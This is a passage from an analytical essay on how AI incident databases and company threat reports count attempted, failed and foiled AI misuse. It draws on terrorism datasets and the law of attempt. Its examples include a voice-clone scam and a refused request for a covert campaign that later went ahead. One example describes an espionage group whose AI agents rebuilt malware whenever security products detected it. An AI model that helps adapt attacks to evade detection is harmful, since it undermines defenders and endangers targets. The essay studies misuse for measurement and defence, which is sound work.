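# Counting Attempted and Foiled AI Misuse in Incident Records

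## Incident records and misuse that never reached a victim

An incident record is a database entry that describes a bounded event and lists its sources. Several organisations now keep such records for artificial intelligence (AI), covering events from driverless car collisions to court filings with invented citations. Some entries concern AI misuse, in which a person or group intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or help cause it. Examples include scams with cloned voices, covert propaganda campaigns, and malicious software that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help.

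Many such schemes fail. A plot, meaning a concrete plan to cause harm, may end because the perpetrator makes a mistake or loses interest. Someone else may also stop it, such as when a company closes an account, a bank holds a payment, or the police make an arrest. Some plots never get beyond a few typed questions. Database maintainers have to decide which of these cases to record, and those who run the main databases have made different choices.

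### Where the records come from

AI incident databases draw on public reports. Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), using news articles, court filings, company disclosures and similar documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident, roughly, as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. It separates the event from the documents about it, so ten articles about one scam should give one record with ten reports attached, and a lawsuit a year later adds an eleventh report. The editors do not rule on whether the allegations are true.

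The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies mostly on machines for sorting. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could, and everything else. The models receive about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD puts the output at around ten a day in one place and 30 in another, and says it is probably only a subset of what happens.

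Provider threat reports are AI companies' published accounts of misuse they found on their own services. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators look into suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and sometimes share what they learned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" because it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI also publishes selected cases. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

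Terrorism event datasets were conceived much earlier than AI incident records, and their makers have faced most of the same problems. The best known is the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by START, a University of Maryland research consortium. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) reports more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, all drawn from public sources. START excludes plots that nobody set out to carry out, but the *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers both attacks and disrupted plots. The same arrest can therefore appear in one dataset and not the other without either team having made a mistake.

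### Victims and interceptors

The victim of a completed harm usually has a reason to report it to the police, a bank, a lawyer or a journalist, and from there the event can enter a database. When someone stops a plot before it harms anyone, often only the perpetrator and the interceptor, the person or organisation that stopped it, know it existed. The interceptor then decides whether to tell anyone else and how to describe its seriousness.

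This asymmetry is strongest when the plot has not yet reached a target. Once the perpetrator launches it against a real target, the target may notice. Someone who hangs up on a cloned voice, for example, has stopped the attempt and can report it without any company's help.

Victims also often cannot tell that AI was involved. A person who has lost money to a telephone fraud may not know that the voice was synthetic, let alone which tool produced it. The AI company usually has the conversation in which the user planned something, but often cannot tell what the user did next. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, faced this problem when they built a risk score for accounts that Anthropic had banned. The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. A person who clearly meant harm and had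 built working malware would score zero if the company saw no sign of a victim. The researchers added the components instead, so such cases stayed visible. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

An invented case shows how this affects a count. A man wants to defraud a retired teacher. He asks a chatbot for a script in which he poses as her grandson, and the chatbot refuses. He turns to another firm's voice-cloning tool, which does what he wants. He calls her, she believes him, and she goes to her bank to send the money. A clerk becomes suspicious and blocks the payment.

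The man's change of tool is the realistic part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors seldom keep to one platform, and that some use different AI models at different stages of their work. The chatbot company has a record of the refusal but doesn't know about the phone call, while the bank and the teacher know about the call but not the chatbot. The number of incident entries therefore depends on which of them report what they know.

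| What becomes public | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Provider threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A newspaper story about the blocked payment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same story, and another paper's account a week later | 1 | probably 2 | 0 |
| Both AI companies ban the man and add him to a published total, without press coverage | 0 | 0 | 2 accounts |

The AIID figure in the second row is fairly certain, because Atherton and McGregor use almost this case, a bank employee who steps in during a voice-cloning scam, as an example of near harm. If the man had given up when the chatbot refused him, their rules would normally have excluded the case because a built-in safeguard had worked. The third row has a duplicate because the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and expects its system to misclassify later ones as a separate event. In the last row,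 the AIID's editors have only a total of banned accounts, with no identifiable event to record.

### What rests on the counts

People read the totals as trends. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's article on the survey, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, compares this with the OECD monitor's count, which reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. Both counts are rising, but neither independently confirms the other because both depend on press coverage. A rise could come from more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. Atherton and McGregor add that the capacity of their own editors also shapes the record. They warn against presenting the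 counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the incidents occurred.

Terrorism researchers have seen how large such an effect can be. START introduced a new collection process, with automated filtering of news articles, for attacks from 2012 onward, and the recorded world total for that year was much higher than for 2011. START thinks the increase probably reflects partly real events and partly the better process.

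It is even harder to judge safeguards from these numbers. Suppose that 100 plots begin in one year and safeguards stop 60 of them, and that the next year 200 begin and safeguards stop 160. Forty plots are completed each year, so a database of completed harms shows no change, although attempts have doubled and the share that safeguards stop has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. A list of stopped plots rises from 60 to 160, which readers could take as proof of either good defences or a growing threat. Assessments of counterterrorism have the same problem. War on the Rocks' *Terrorism Before and During the War on Terror* notes that attack figures, which leave out foiled plots, could understate the effect of counterterrorism.

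Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. They interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, and they have some independent support, since users increasingly asked for help with tasks that come after a break-in. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample includes only accounts for which the company had enough detail to classify the techniques, so a change in what investigators could see would also change the percentage. Their interpretation is plausible, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

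Governments also act on counts of this kind, or at least quote them. The OECD built its monitor to supply evidence for AI policy. In September 2025 two CSIS researchers reported that left-wing terrorism incidents in the United States had risen from a low base in the first half of the year, while right-wing incidents had fallen considerably. The White House and members of Congress took up the report, and critics objected to how the incidents had been coded. The researchers replied in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* (Byman and McCabe, 2025), accepting much of the criticism. With so few incidents a year, they write, a handful of borderline cases can change the apparent pattern. One of their borderline cases is an unfinished plot whose planner walked up to the police and surrendered.

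### What terrorism research can lend, and where it stops

Terrorism researchers face similar conditions. Their subjects hide, and police and intelligence agencies try to intervene before anyone gets hurt, so much of the evidence comes from those agencies. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) uses an original dataset to infer that many jihadist attacks against Americans at home fail or are foiled. It compares what the public learns about terrorism to the tip of an iceberg, because people see the attacks that take place but few of the thwarted attempts.

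Terrorism researchers have also argued over such counts for a long time, sometimes bitterly. After CSIS published an analysis in 2020 of 893 attacks and foiled plots since 1994, a critic writing for HSToday, a homeland security news site, listed it among recent reports whose serious flaws risked undermining public confidence in terrorism experts. These disputes have led to written inclusion rules, fields that let users filter out doubtful cases, and a good deal of candour about what the numbers mean. Byman and McCabe say that American agencies gave Islamist threats disproportionate attention after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and therefore found and reported more Islamist plots in the United States. In their view, the apparent frequency of a type of plot often reflects "surveillance intensity rather than objective prevalence". An AI company that puts more investigators on cyber crime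 than on romance scams should expect the same distortion in its figures.

The first problem with the comparison is scale. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) counts 2,944 terrorist incidents worldwide in 2025. The 832 accounts in the Anthropic study involve one type of misuse at one company, and are only some of the accounts it banned. Accounts and attacks are different units, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AI misuse is far more common.

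Much AI misuse is also minor. START requires violence or an immediate threat of it, whereas the AIID includes short-lived harm to someone's reputation. American terrorism data has so few cases that a few doubtful ones can change a trend. With AI misuse, doubtful cases such as a refused request or a phishing email that nobody opened may well outnumber the clear ones. The total would then depend largely on the inclusion threshold, the rule for how far a plan must have gone to be counted.

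Foiled bombings and foiled AI misuse are also handled by different organisations. When the police foil a bombing, they normally arrest someone, and charges and a trial can follow, with documents that outsiders may read and defence lawyers may contest. An AI company enforces its own terms of use by banning the account. It keeps the evidence on its own servers and chooses what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant but none in appearing popular with criminals. It has an advantage over most police forces in that it may hold the plan in the planner's own words, but it cannot detain anyone. A ban disrupts a plot in the sense that the perpetrator loses an account or a tool, but the person remains free to continue elsewhere, and the company may never find out.

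## Attempts: when planning starts to count

Terrorism datasets have very different thresholds for including a plot. Criminal laws set other thresholds, because courts need to know when an unfinished crime deserves punishment. These thresholds range from a conversation to the moment an attacker leaves the house.

### The Global Terrorism Database

START applies the strictest of these rules to its Global Terrorism Database (GTD). The GTD codebook excludes "plots or conspiracies that are not enacted, or at least attempted". The attackers must be "'out the door,' en route to execute the attack", and "planning, reconnaissance, and acquiring supplies do not meet this threshold".

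The GTD counts an attack once the attacker has set out, even if the attack fails. START gives three examples: a planted bomb that fails to detonate, an arsonist whom the authorities intercept before he lights the fire, and an assassin who fails to kill the target. The GTD records each with the success field set to 0. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the database includes failed attacks but excludes "foiled or failed plots". As the arson example shows, this exclusion does not cover attacks that the police stopped after the attacker set out. The GTD also excludes threats that nobody acts on.

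This line is useful because outsiders can see when someone crosses it. A witness may notice a man carrying petrol towards a building, and a reporter can check the story, which suits a database that requires at least one independent, reliable source for every event. Applying the rule still takes judgement. Individual data collectors decide, supervisors review their decisions, and the hardest cases can go to an advisory board.

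The same consortium sets a lower threshold for its database of premeditated violence in the United States. Under START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026), a foiled plot counts if the perpetrator had identified a potential target and taken at least one step to prepare, such as acquiring a weapon or its parts, watching the target, raising money, recruiting helpers or writing a manifesto. A threat without preparation does not count, even if it led to criminal charges. A man arrested at home with a rifle and a plan of his old school would therefore be in T2V but not in the GTD.

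### Nesser's plots and their grades

Petter Nesser, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, had the job in 2003 of mapping the jihadist threat to Europe. His most tangible evidence concerned plots that the security services had stopped, and he wrote a master's thesis on terrorism in Europe that covered no attacks. He explains his method in the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, the text of a lecture.

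Nesser includes every attack, and includes a foiled plot when there is sound evidence of a jihadist intention, a specified target, and material preparations such as bombs, guns, maps or a reconnaissance video. A clear statement by the authorities that an attack was in the making can substitute for evidence of a specified target. He counts a plot as launched only when the perpetrators physically try to hurt the target. If police stop an attacker on the way there, START counts an attack and Nesser counts a foiled plot, so subtracting one dataset from the other can miscount the plots that never became attacks.

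He then grades each case by how well the sources document the perpetrator, the target and the preparation. A plot with all three well documented is category 1, and a plot with two is category 2. If all three are uncertain, the plot is category 3, and he does not use it as a unit of analysis. He does not say in the lecture how he grades a plot with only one well documented.

These grades measure how strong the evidence for a plot is, not how far the plot got. For example, Nesser's *Chronology of Jihadism in Europe 1994–2015* puts the cases of Richard Reid and Saajid Badat in category 1. In December 2001 Reid tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami with explosives in his shoes, and passengers and crew restrained him. Al-Qaida associates had recruited Badat for a similar mission, but he told his contact that he was backing out. When British police arrested him in December 2003, they found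 explosives and a detonator in his house. Under the GTD rule, Reid's case clearly counts, but Badat's does not because he gave up before setting out.

Nesser drops category 3 because counting it would lead him to over-report plots. A lot of information about a foiled plot tends to come out at the time of the arrests, but little more emerges until the trial, when the case can look quite different. In November 2002, for example, British media reported that police had arrested a group of North Africans on suspicion of planning a cyanide attack on the London Underground. Searches turned up false travel documents but no chemicals or explosives, and three of the suspects were released after questioning. Nesser still lists such cases in the chronology because one that looked insignificant at first may turn out to matter, and he revises the grades as more information comes out.

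Whether to count vague cases also affects trends. According to *Chronology of Jihadism in Western Europe 1994–2007*, planned and executed attacks rose steadily over the period except in category 3, the vague cases, probably because cases had become more substantial. A total that included category 3 would have risen more slowly.

The grading also takes judgement. In 2002 German investigators found gunpowder, pipes and three hundred pounds of suitable chemicals in the possession of a couple suspected of planning to attack an American base in Heidelberg. That looks like two of the three elements, a target and material steps, but Nesser put the case in category 3, noting that he had found no reports linking the couple to organised jihadist networks. He gave another plot, from 2001, the grade C2/C3. A second researcher with the same press cuttings might well put a few cases in different categories.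 But avoiding such judgements by counting only attacks would miss 58.2 per cent of the activity, according to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which presents the dataset that came out of this work.

### The criminal law of attempt

Courts also have to decide when planning becomes an attempt. Under one traditional approach, called proximity, they consider how much the person still had to do to complete the crime. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, focuses instead on what the person has already done, as vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains.

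Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* gives the definition. A person must have the state of mind that the full crime requires, and must also do one of the following:

- purposely do something that would be the crime if the circumstances were as he believes them to be;
- where the crime consists in causing a result, do something with the purpose of causing it, or in the belief that it will follow without further conduct on his part;
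- take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that he has planned to end in the crime.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists the code's seven examples of a substantial step, which reach well back into preparation. They include lying in wait, luring the victim to the scene, scouting the place where the crime is to happen, and collecting or making materials for it. START explicitly excludes two of these, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies. As a safeguard, the code requires that the step strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, which dates from 1972, enacts this model, with both the substantial step and the requirement of strong corroboration.

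English law is stricter. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence and an intent to commit it. A New Zealand court, quoted in a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), said that clear intent cannot turn a merely preparatory act into an attempt, but that knowing the plan lets a judge classify the act with more certainty. English courts have sometimes decided whether an act was more than merely preparatory without considering the defendant's intention.

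Both systems also punish impossible attempts. Under the English Act a person can be guilty "even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible", and the court judges intent on the facts as the person believed them to be. This covers a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket and a bomber whose device an undercover officer has made harmless. Terrorism datasets follow much the same logic when they record a bomb that could never have gone off. If a man buys worthless ingredients for a bomb, their worthlessness is no defence, but the prosecutor must still show that buying them was more than preparation.

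### The POICN ladder

START's Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced it, reports 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Coders record how far each case got through a series of stages, instead of drawing one line between plots that count and plots that don't.

The makers set out the broad classes in a 2014 article for War on the Rocks. The lowest, plot or pursuit, ranges from a group discussing seeking or using an agent to unsuccessful attempts to acquire one. Possession means the group acquired the agent but did not use it. Actual attacks rank above that. The codebook makes finer distinctions, including a value for a perpetrator who has a weapon and threatens to use it. A finished weapon may be crude. Radioactive material that someone plans to leave in a building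 counts if there is evidence of that intent.

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the current version of START's event database, which has grown to 593 events. Of these, 284 are attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 (52 per cent) ended before an attempt, so a GTD-style rule would exclude them.

Removing them would also reorder the table. The database has 22 right-wing events and 22 anti-abortion events. All of the anti-abortion events were attacks or attempted attacks, compared with two of the right-wing ones. Russia has 50 events to Cambodia's 19, but Cambodia has more attacks, 16 to 13. Readers need the long list to see which groups take an interest in such weapons, and the short one to see where people have used them. A ladder serves both purposes because readers can filter by stage. It doesn't correct for uneven reporting, so a country whose authorities publish little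 about early plots will still appear to have few of them.

### Strict or low: the airliner plot

The case for a strict threshold rests partly on the difficulty of verifying foiled plots. Public information about them usually comes from leaks early in an investigation or from intelligence officials, and Nesser concedes that a state may have an interest in manipulating it, either to justify its countermeasures or to break up a group that has not yet planned anything definite. He thinks this problem is probably not too large in democracies, where institutions check the security services. A strict threshold also makes counts easier to compare across countries. Setting out with a bomb is much the same act in any country, but what counts as planning depends on how early the police intervene and how much they disclose.

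In 2006, however, the security services foiled a plot that Byman and McCabe describe as a plan by al-Qaeda and its affiliates to bomb nine transatlantic flights simultaneously. The plot is the reason passengers can no longer carry unregulated amounts of liquid aboard, but the GTD has no entry for it. Nesser points out in the University of Oslo lecture that it could have killed more people than jihadists have killed in Europe in total since the 1990s. A dataset that omits it gives a poor idea of what jihadists in Europe were trying to do that year.

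A low threshold can also let in poorly supported cases, as another example from Nesser shows. In November 2002 American authorities warned of an al-Qaida plan to put truck bombs on several European ferries at once, and ferry companies all over Europe tightened their security. The information came from an anonymous source, and Nesser put the plot in category 3. Like the airliner plot, it involved simultaneous attacks on transport and the prospect of mass death, but the evidence for it was weaker. Lowering the threshold because the excluded cases may be the gravest also admits cases that merely sound grave, and these are easy to come by because anyone can make an anonymous claim about a large attack. The usefulness of a low threshold therefore depends on how well the evidence for each case is graded.

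In a database as large as the GTD, an entry for the airliner plot would make no visible difference, because it would show no deaths, just like the entry for a dud pipe bomb. The plot is a strong reason to record early plots, with a note of what the plotters intended, but a weak reason to count them as attacks. Because there is no agreed definition of terrorism, the GTD already includes doubtful cases and lets users filter them out. It does not do the same for early plots, and the airliner plot suggests that it should have.

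### A surrender on the National Mall

In January 2025 a 24-year-old turned herself in to police on the National Mall in Washington. She was carrying two Molotov cocktails, a folding knife and a lighter, and said she intended to kill senior officials in the Trump administration. Byman and McCabe write that reasonable people can disagree over whether this was a terrorist plot.

Her case is fairly easy to count under the lower thresholds. She had potential targets in mind and had acquired weapons, which is all T2V requires. The case also has all three of Nesser's elements, apart from his restriction to jihadists. Like her, Badat gave up voluntarily, and his plot still counts.

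The GTD rule is harder to apply here, although it is supposed to be the easier one. The GTD itself will not settle the case, because START lost the funding for data collection partway through 2021. A coder following its codebook would know that she left home with weapons, but would have to decide whether she was on her way to an attack or to the police. If she gave up the plan before leaving, the journey was a surrender. If she gave it up on the Mall, she had been en route to an attack and the case should be included. Counting from departure works well when departure reveals intent, but here the facts of the journey are the same in both versions.

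### Applying the thresholds to AI misuse

None of these rules fits AI misuse as written. T2V leaves out crimes with a purely financial motive, and the GTD leaves out non-violent ones. But one can still apply their thresholds for when planning counts to AI misuse. START has done something similar. Binder describes its new database of CBRN crimes without an ideological motive, which has 71 events so far and uses the same basic coding scheme as the older one.

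The man who wants to defraud a retired teacher by posing as her grandson could end his plan, or have it ended, at any of five steps. He might only tell a chatbot what he wants to do, ask it for a script and be refused, ask and receive one, make a recording in the grandson's voice, or call her. The table shows how each rule would classify each step.

| Furthest step reached | GTD | T2V and Nesser's dataset | Substantial step (Model Penal Code) | More than merely preparatory (England) | POICN ladder |
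|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a wish | No | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Makes a request, which the AI refuses | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, as pursuit |
| Receives an answer | No | If a target is known | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, as pursuit |
| Has a harmful artefact | No | If a target is known | Usually | Probably not | Yes, as possession |
| Approaches a real target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as attempted use |

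The cells are judgements by analogy, and some need defending.

The stated wish doesn't fit easily even in POICN, because its lowest class begins with a group discussing the possibility of an attack, and a man typing to a chatbot isn't a group. The distinction makes some sense because two people who discuss a crime may encourage each other, and if they agree to commit it they may be guilty of conspiracy before either has done anything else. A chatbot cannot be a party to such an agreement. T2V would also exclude the man, as someone who had made a threat but taken no step towards carrying it out.

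The T2V codebook treats writing a manifesto as preparation, so a document can count as a step. Nesser accepts maps and reconnaissance videos, which are also just information. By the same reasoning, obtaining a script that uses the grandson's name and mentions the teacher's bank should count. Getting an answer to a general question about how banks check large payments should not, because too many honest people ask it. The Model Penal Code's requirement that a step strongly corroborate criminal purpose separates the two cases quite well, and it suits AI misuse better than a list of forbidden topics.

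A fake recording of the grandson pleading for money has hardly any lawful use, so it resembles another of the code's seven examples, the possession of materials specially designed for unlawful use. On the POICN ladder it counts as possession, even if the imitation is poor. English courts would probably regard it as preparation for the fraud, since the scammer has yet to speak to the victim. This step also needs an exception that terrorism datasets rarely require, because some artefacts are harmful as soon as they exist. The clearest example is sexual images of a real child. Someone who makes such an image has completed the misuse even if he never sends it to anyone, so it is a mistake to file the case under preparation.

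All the rules would count the phone call as an attempt. It is harder to decide what counts as being "out the door" when nobody has to leave the house. The GTD excludes reconnaissance, which suggests that it would not count looking up the teacher's number or probing a company's network for weaknesses, but would count ringing her or trying to break in. The Model Penal Code would count some of the probing. Whichever rule a database adopts, fewer cases will end just after this threshold than in terrorism, because a man with a finished recording only has to dial, and there may be no journey during which the police could intervene, as they could while an arsonist crosses a city.

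AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, require even fewer steps from the user. One instruction could cover the script, the recording and the call, and coders would then have to infer how far the misuse went from what the system did afterward.

### Is a refused request an attempt?

When the chatbot refuses to write the script, the man has attempted to obtain a script, but he has not yet attempted the fraud, which is what a count of misuse is concerned with. POICN puts unsuccessful attempts to acquire an agent in the plot or pursuit class, well below attempted use. Most refused requests belong in the same class because they are preparation, often at an early stage.

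The New Zealand ruling applies fairly directly even though the man declared his purpose in writing, which few arsonists do. His declaration makes it easier to be sure what the request was for, but the request was still several steps short of reaching the teacher.

Many refused requests should not count even as preparation. People ask chatbots for harmful things out of curiosity, for a novel, to test the safeguards or in anger. A substantial step is good evidence of intent partly because it takes effort. The couple in Heidelberg had to acquire and store three hundred pounds of chemicals, which people rarely do on a whim, whereas typing a request takes seconds. A refused request on its own is therefore very weak evidence of intent, and it should not be recorded as an event if nothing else points to a plan. A named victim, or a return to the same plan over several days, would change that.

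One kind of refused request does amount to an attempt. Suppose the man has an agent with access to a telephone line and a cloned voice, and tells it to ring the teacher and persuade her to transfer her savings. The agent refuses, but the man has already done everything he thought he needed to do to get the money. That is close to the second branch of the Model Penal Code's definition. The code also lists soliciting an innocent agent, someone who does the criminal's work without sharing the guilt, among its substantial steps. A court may or may not put software in that class. It might instead treat the agent as a tool, which would make the man like a gunman whose weapon jams. Either way, the request counts as an attempt. It would count even if nothing could have made the system obey, because the law judges him on the facts as he believed them to be.

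The test should be what the user still had to do when the AI refused. The refusal stopped preparation if he needed the answer to go on and do something harmful. It stopped an attempt if giving the instruction was the last thing he had to do and the instruction was directed at a real target. The editors of the AI Incident Database would normally leave out both cases, but they are interested in how AI systems performed, and a count of attempts measures what people tried to do.

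Requests that stopped at preparation are still worth recording somewhere if they include a plan and a target. Binder found that 12 of the 32 CBRN plots that perpetrators are known to have abandoned led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State gave up a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plan before the authorities intervened. A user refused by one chatbot may likewise try another. Such records are hard to verify, though. Nesser tries to check each source on a plot against others, but the company's account is usually the only source on a refused request.

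## Failed, foiled and disrupted: recording how an attempt ended

Among cases that pass the inclusion threshold, the GTD enters a 0 in the success field both for a bomber whose device is faulty and for an arsonist whom police intercept. Anyone who wants to know how much policing helps needs to tell these cases apart, and a yes/no field does not let them.

Even whether an attack failed can be hard to decide. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, points out that the 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed several people but might still count as a failure if the bombers wanted far more destruction. An attack that hurts nobody might count as a success if it brings publicity. On Christmas Day 2009 a man set off a device aboard an airliner. The US National Counterterrorism Center recorded this as an attack because the device had detonated, while Dahl recorded it as a failed attack because it killed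 nobody and did no significant damage.

### Four variables for each plot

Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson ran a START project that used four variables instead of one. They collected 121 jihadist plots against the United States and 314 in allied countries, all between 1993 and 2017. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) gives the definitions:

- Completed: the perpetrators carried out their intended actions to the final stage, whether or not these had the physical effect they wanted.
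- Successful: they achieved the violent act they had planned, whatever the number of deaths or the later consequences.
- Failed: the plot fell short because of something internal to it, either a mechanical mistake or a change of intention.
- Foiled: the plot fell short because someone intervened, whether a member of the public, a friend or relative, or the authorities.

The variables are independent, so one plot can have any combination of them. The American plots divide as follows.

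| Outcome | Plots |
|---|---|
| Successful only | 15 |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 |
| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 |
| Partly successful, partly failed and partly foiled | 2 |
| Failed only | 6 |
| Failed and foiled | 7 |
| Foiled only | 83 |

START reports all of these figures except the last, which is the remainder of the 121 plots. Including it, 99 plots, or 82 per cent, were wholly or partly foiled, which matches the percentage START reports.

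With a single success field, the researchers would have had to decide how to classify the ten partial successes. The success rate is 12 per cent without them and 21 per cent with them. The remaining plots would have gone into one group, although outsiders stopped 83 of them and the plotters ruined or abandoned six by themselves. Using four variables does make the results harder to present. Twenty-five plots had some success, 16 involved a failure and 99 involved an intervention. These add up to 140 for 121 plots because some plots fall into more than one category, so a pie chart would not suit them.

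Undercover operations show why it helps to separate completion from success. Sixty-one of the plots came to light when the plotters first communicated their intent, and 12 of those reached the final stage before anyone stopped them. In most of the 12, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited until the plotter tried to set off a fake bomb or collected weapons he thought worked. By START's definitions, a plotter who presses the button on a dud bomb from an undercover officer has completed his plot but not succeeded, and the officers have foiled him.

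In his earlier study, Dahl grouped such cases with plots that someone had stopped at an earlier stage, rather than counting them as attempted attacks. A case in which a man presses the button therefore counts as a completed plot under one scheme but not as an attempt under the other.

### What stopped 176 plots

Dahl's 2011 study covers only unsuccessful plots and counts 176 against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. He counts a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it neither killed anyone it targeted nor caused significant destruction. Outsiders, mostly police and intelligence officers, thwarted 128. Fifteen were attempted but failed in execution. The plotters called off nine, including Saajid Badat's shoe bombing. Public sources on the other 24 were too sparse or contradictory to classify how they ended.

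START's project would code an attempt as "failed" whether the bomb malfunctioned or the attacker changed his mind, whereas Dahl records the two separately. Dahl's approach is better for studying deterrence, because an attacker who changes his mind, unlike one whose bomb malfunctions, has responded to something, even if only to fear.

Keeping the 24 unknown cases as a separate group is also useful. They make up 22 per cent of the overseas plots and 8 per cent of the domestic ones, so if Dahl had assigned each of them to a definite category, the comparison between the two would have rested partly on guesses.

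He then looked at what had thwarted the 128, allowing more than one factor for each. Of the 89 domestic cases, 66 involved human intelligence, by which he means informants, undercover agents and tips from the public. Telephone or internet monitoring played a part in 11, chance encounters with the police in eight, and the interrogation of detainees in seven. In five cases the plotters had announced their plans or made public threats. Overseas, 22 of 39 cases involved intelligence or security operations abroad, and 14 involved human intelligence. Dahl concludes that agencies mostly stop plots by obtaining precise information about them, and seldom through an analyst's skill in connecting scattered clues.

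The figures support this as a description of foiled plots. They are weaker evidence of what works, as Dahl acknowledges, because informants may also have been close to plots that succeeded, and his data leaves out successful plots.

START's later project assigns each foiled plot one primary means. Surveillance comes first with 36 per cent, followed by informants with 29 per cent, and tips from the community or family account for 17 per cent. Informants and tips together make up less than half, against three quarters for human intelligence in Dahl's domestic cases. The two datasets cover different plots, but some of the gap must come from the coding rules, because Dahl's broad category includes any case in which an informant played a part, even if another means was primary.

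Coders who must choose between "failed" and "foiled" can lose information about how a plot ended, as one of Dahl's cases shows. In 1995 a group planning to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific started a fire in their Manila apartment, which drew the attention of the Philippine authorities. Dahl lists this as a plot that law enforcement thwarted. Under START's definitions it could be both failed and foiled, which seems fairer because the plotters' own fire led the police to discover the plot.

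### Who or what ended the misuse

Some of the people and systems that can stop AI misuse have no counterpart in terrorism. For each of the main ones, the table gives the code that fits if the effort really ended there and what the source usually does not know.

| Who or what intervened | Code if the effort ended there | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system, by refusing | Foiled | Whether the user found help elsewhere |
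| The AI company, by banning an account | Foiled | Whether the user opened another account or changed company |
| The target, or its security software | Foiled | Whether the perpetrator moved on to another target |
| A third party, such as a bank or a social media platform | Foiled | Whether the perpetrator used AI at all |
| The police | Foiled | Whether the perpetrator would have gone through with it |
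| The perpetrator, by error or change of mind | Failed | Often, that there was a plot |

If a chatbot writes malicious code that doesn't run, the attempt failed because the perpetrator's means were faulty. If the chatbot declines to write the code and the perpetrator gives up, the attempt was foiled, because the developers trained the system to decline. A phishing attempt is also foiled if a filter catches the email. If the email reaches the victim but is too clumsy to fool anybody, the attempt failed, though a coder could reasonably credit the victim's good sense and record it as foiled. Database maintainers will have to pick a rule for such cases and publish it.

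A change of mind is especially hard to identify in an AI company's logs because the user just stops asking, which also happens when a user takes the same plan to another company's chatbot.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how easily a coder could record the wrong outcome. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused and the user went quiet. Anyone coding the case that week would have had good reason to write "foiled by refusal". But at the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help.

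OpenAI's investigators then found hashtags and memes online that matched the report. The most popular meme on one site had 108 views, and some videos had fewer than ten. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The refusal delayed the campaign by a couple of weeks at most. After it launched, the platforms disrupted it, and it had little visible effect.

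The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is accurate, but a coder who relied on it would record the wrong ending. OpenAI learned how the attempt actually ended only because the user returned to ChatGPT after it had refused to help him.

Security software can also stop one version of an attack without ending the attack. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware when they had. Each detection was a success for the defenders, but coding each one as a foiled attempt would record a single campaign as many defensive successes, even though the group kept stealing email from governments.

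### What companies mean by "disrupted"

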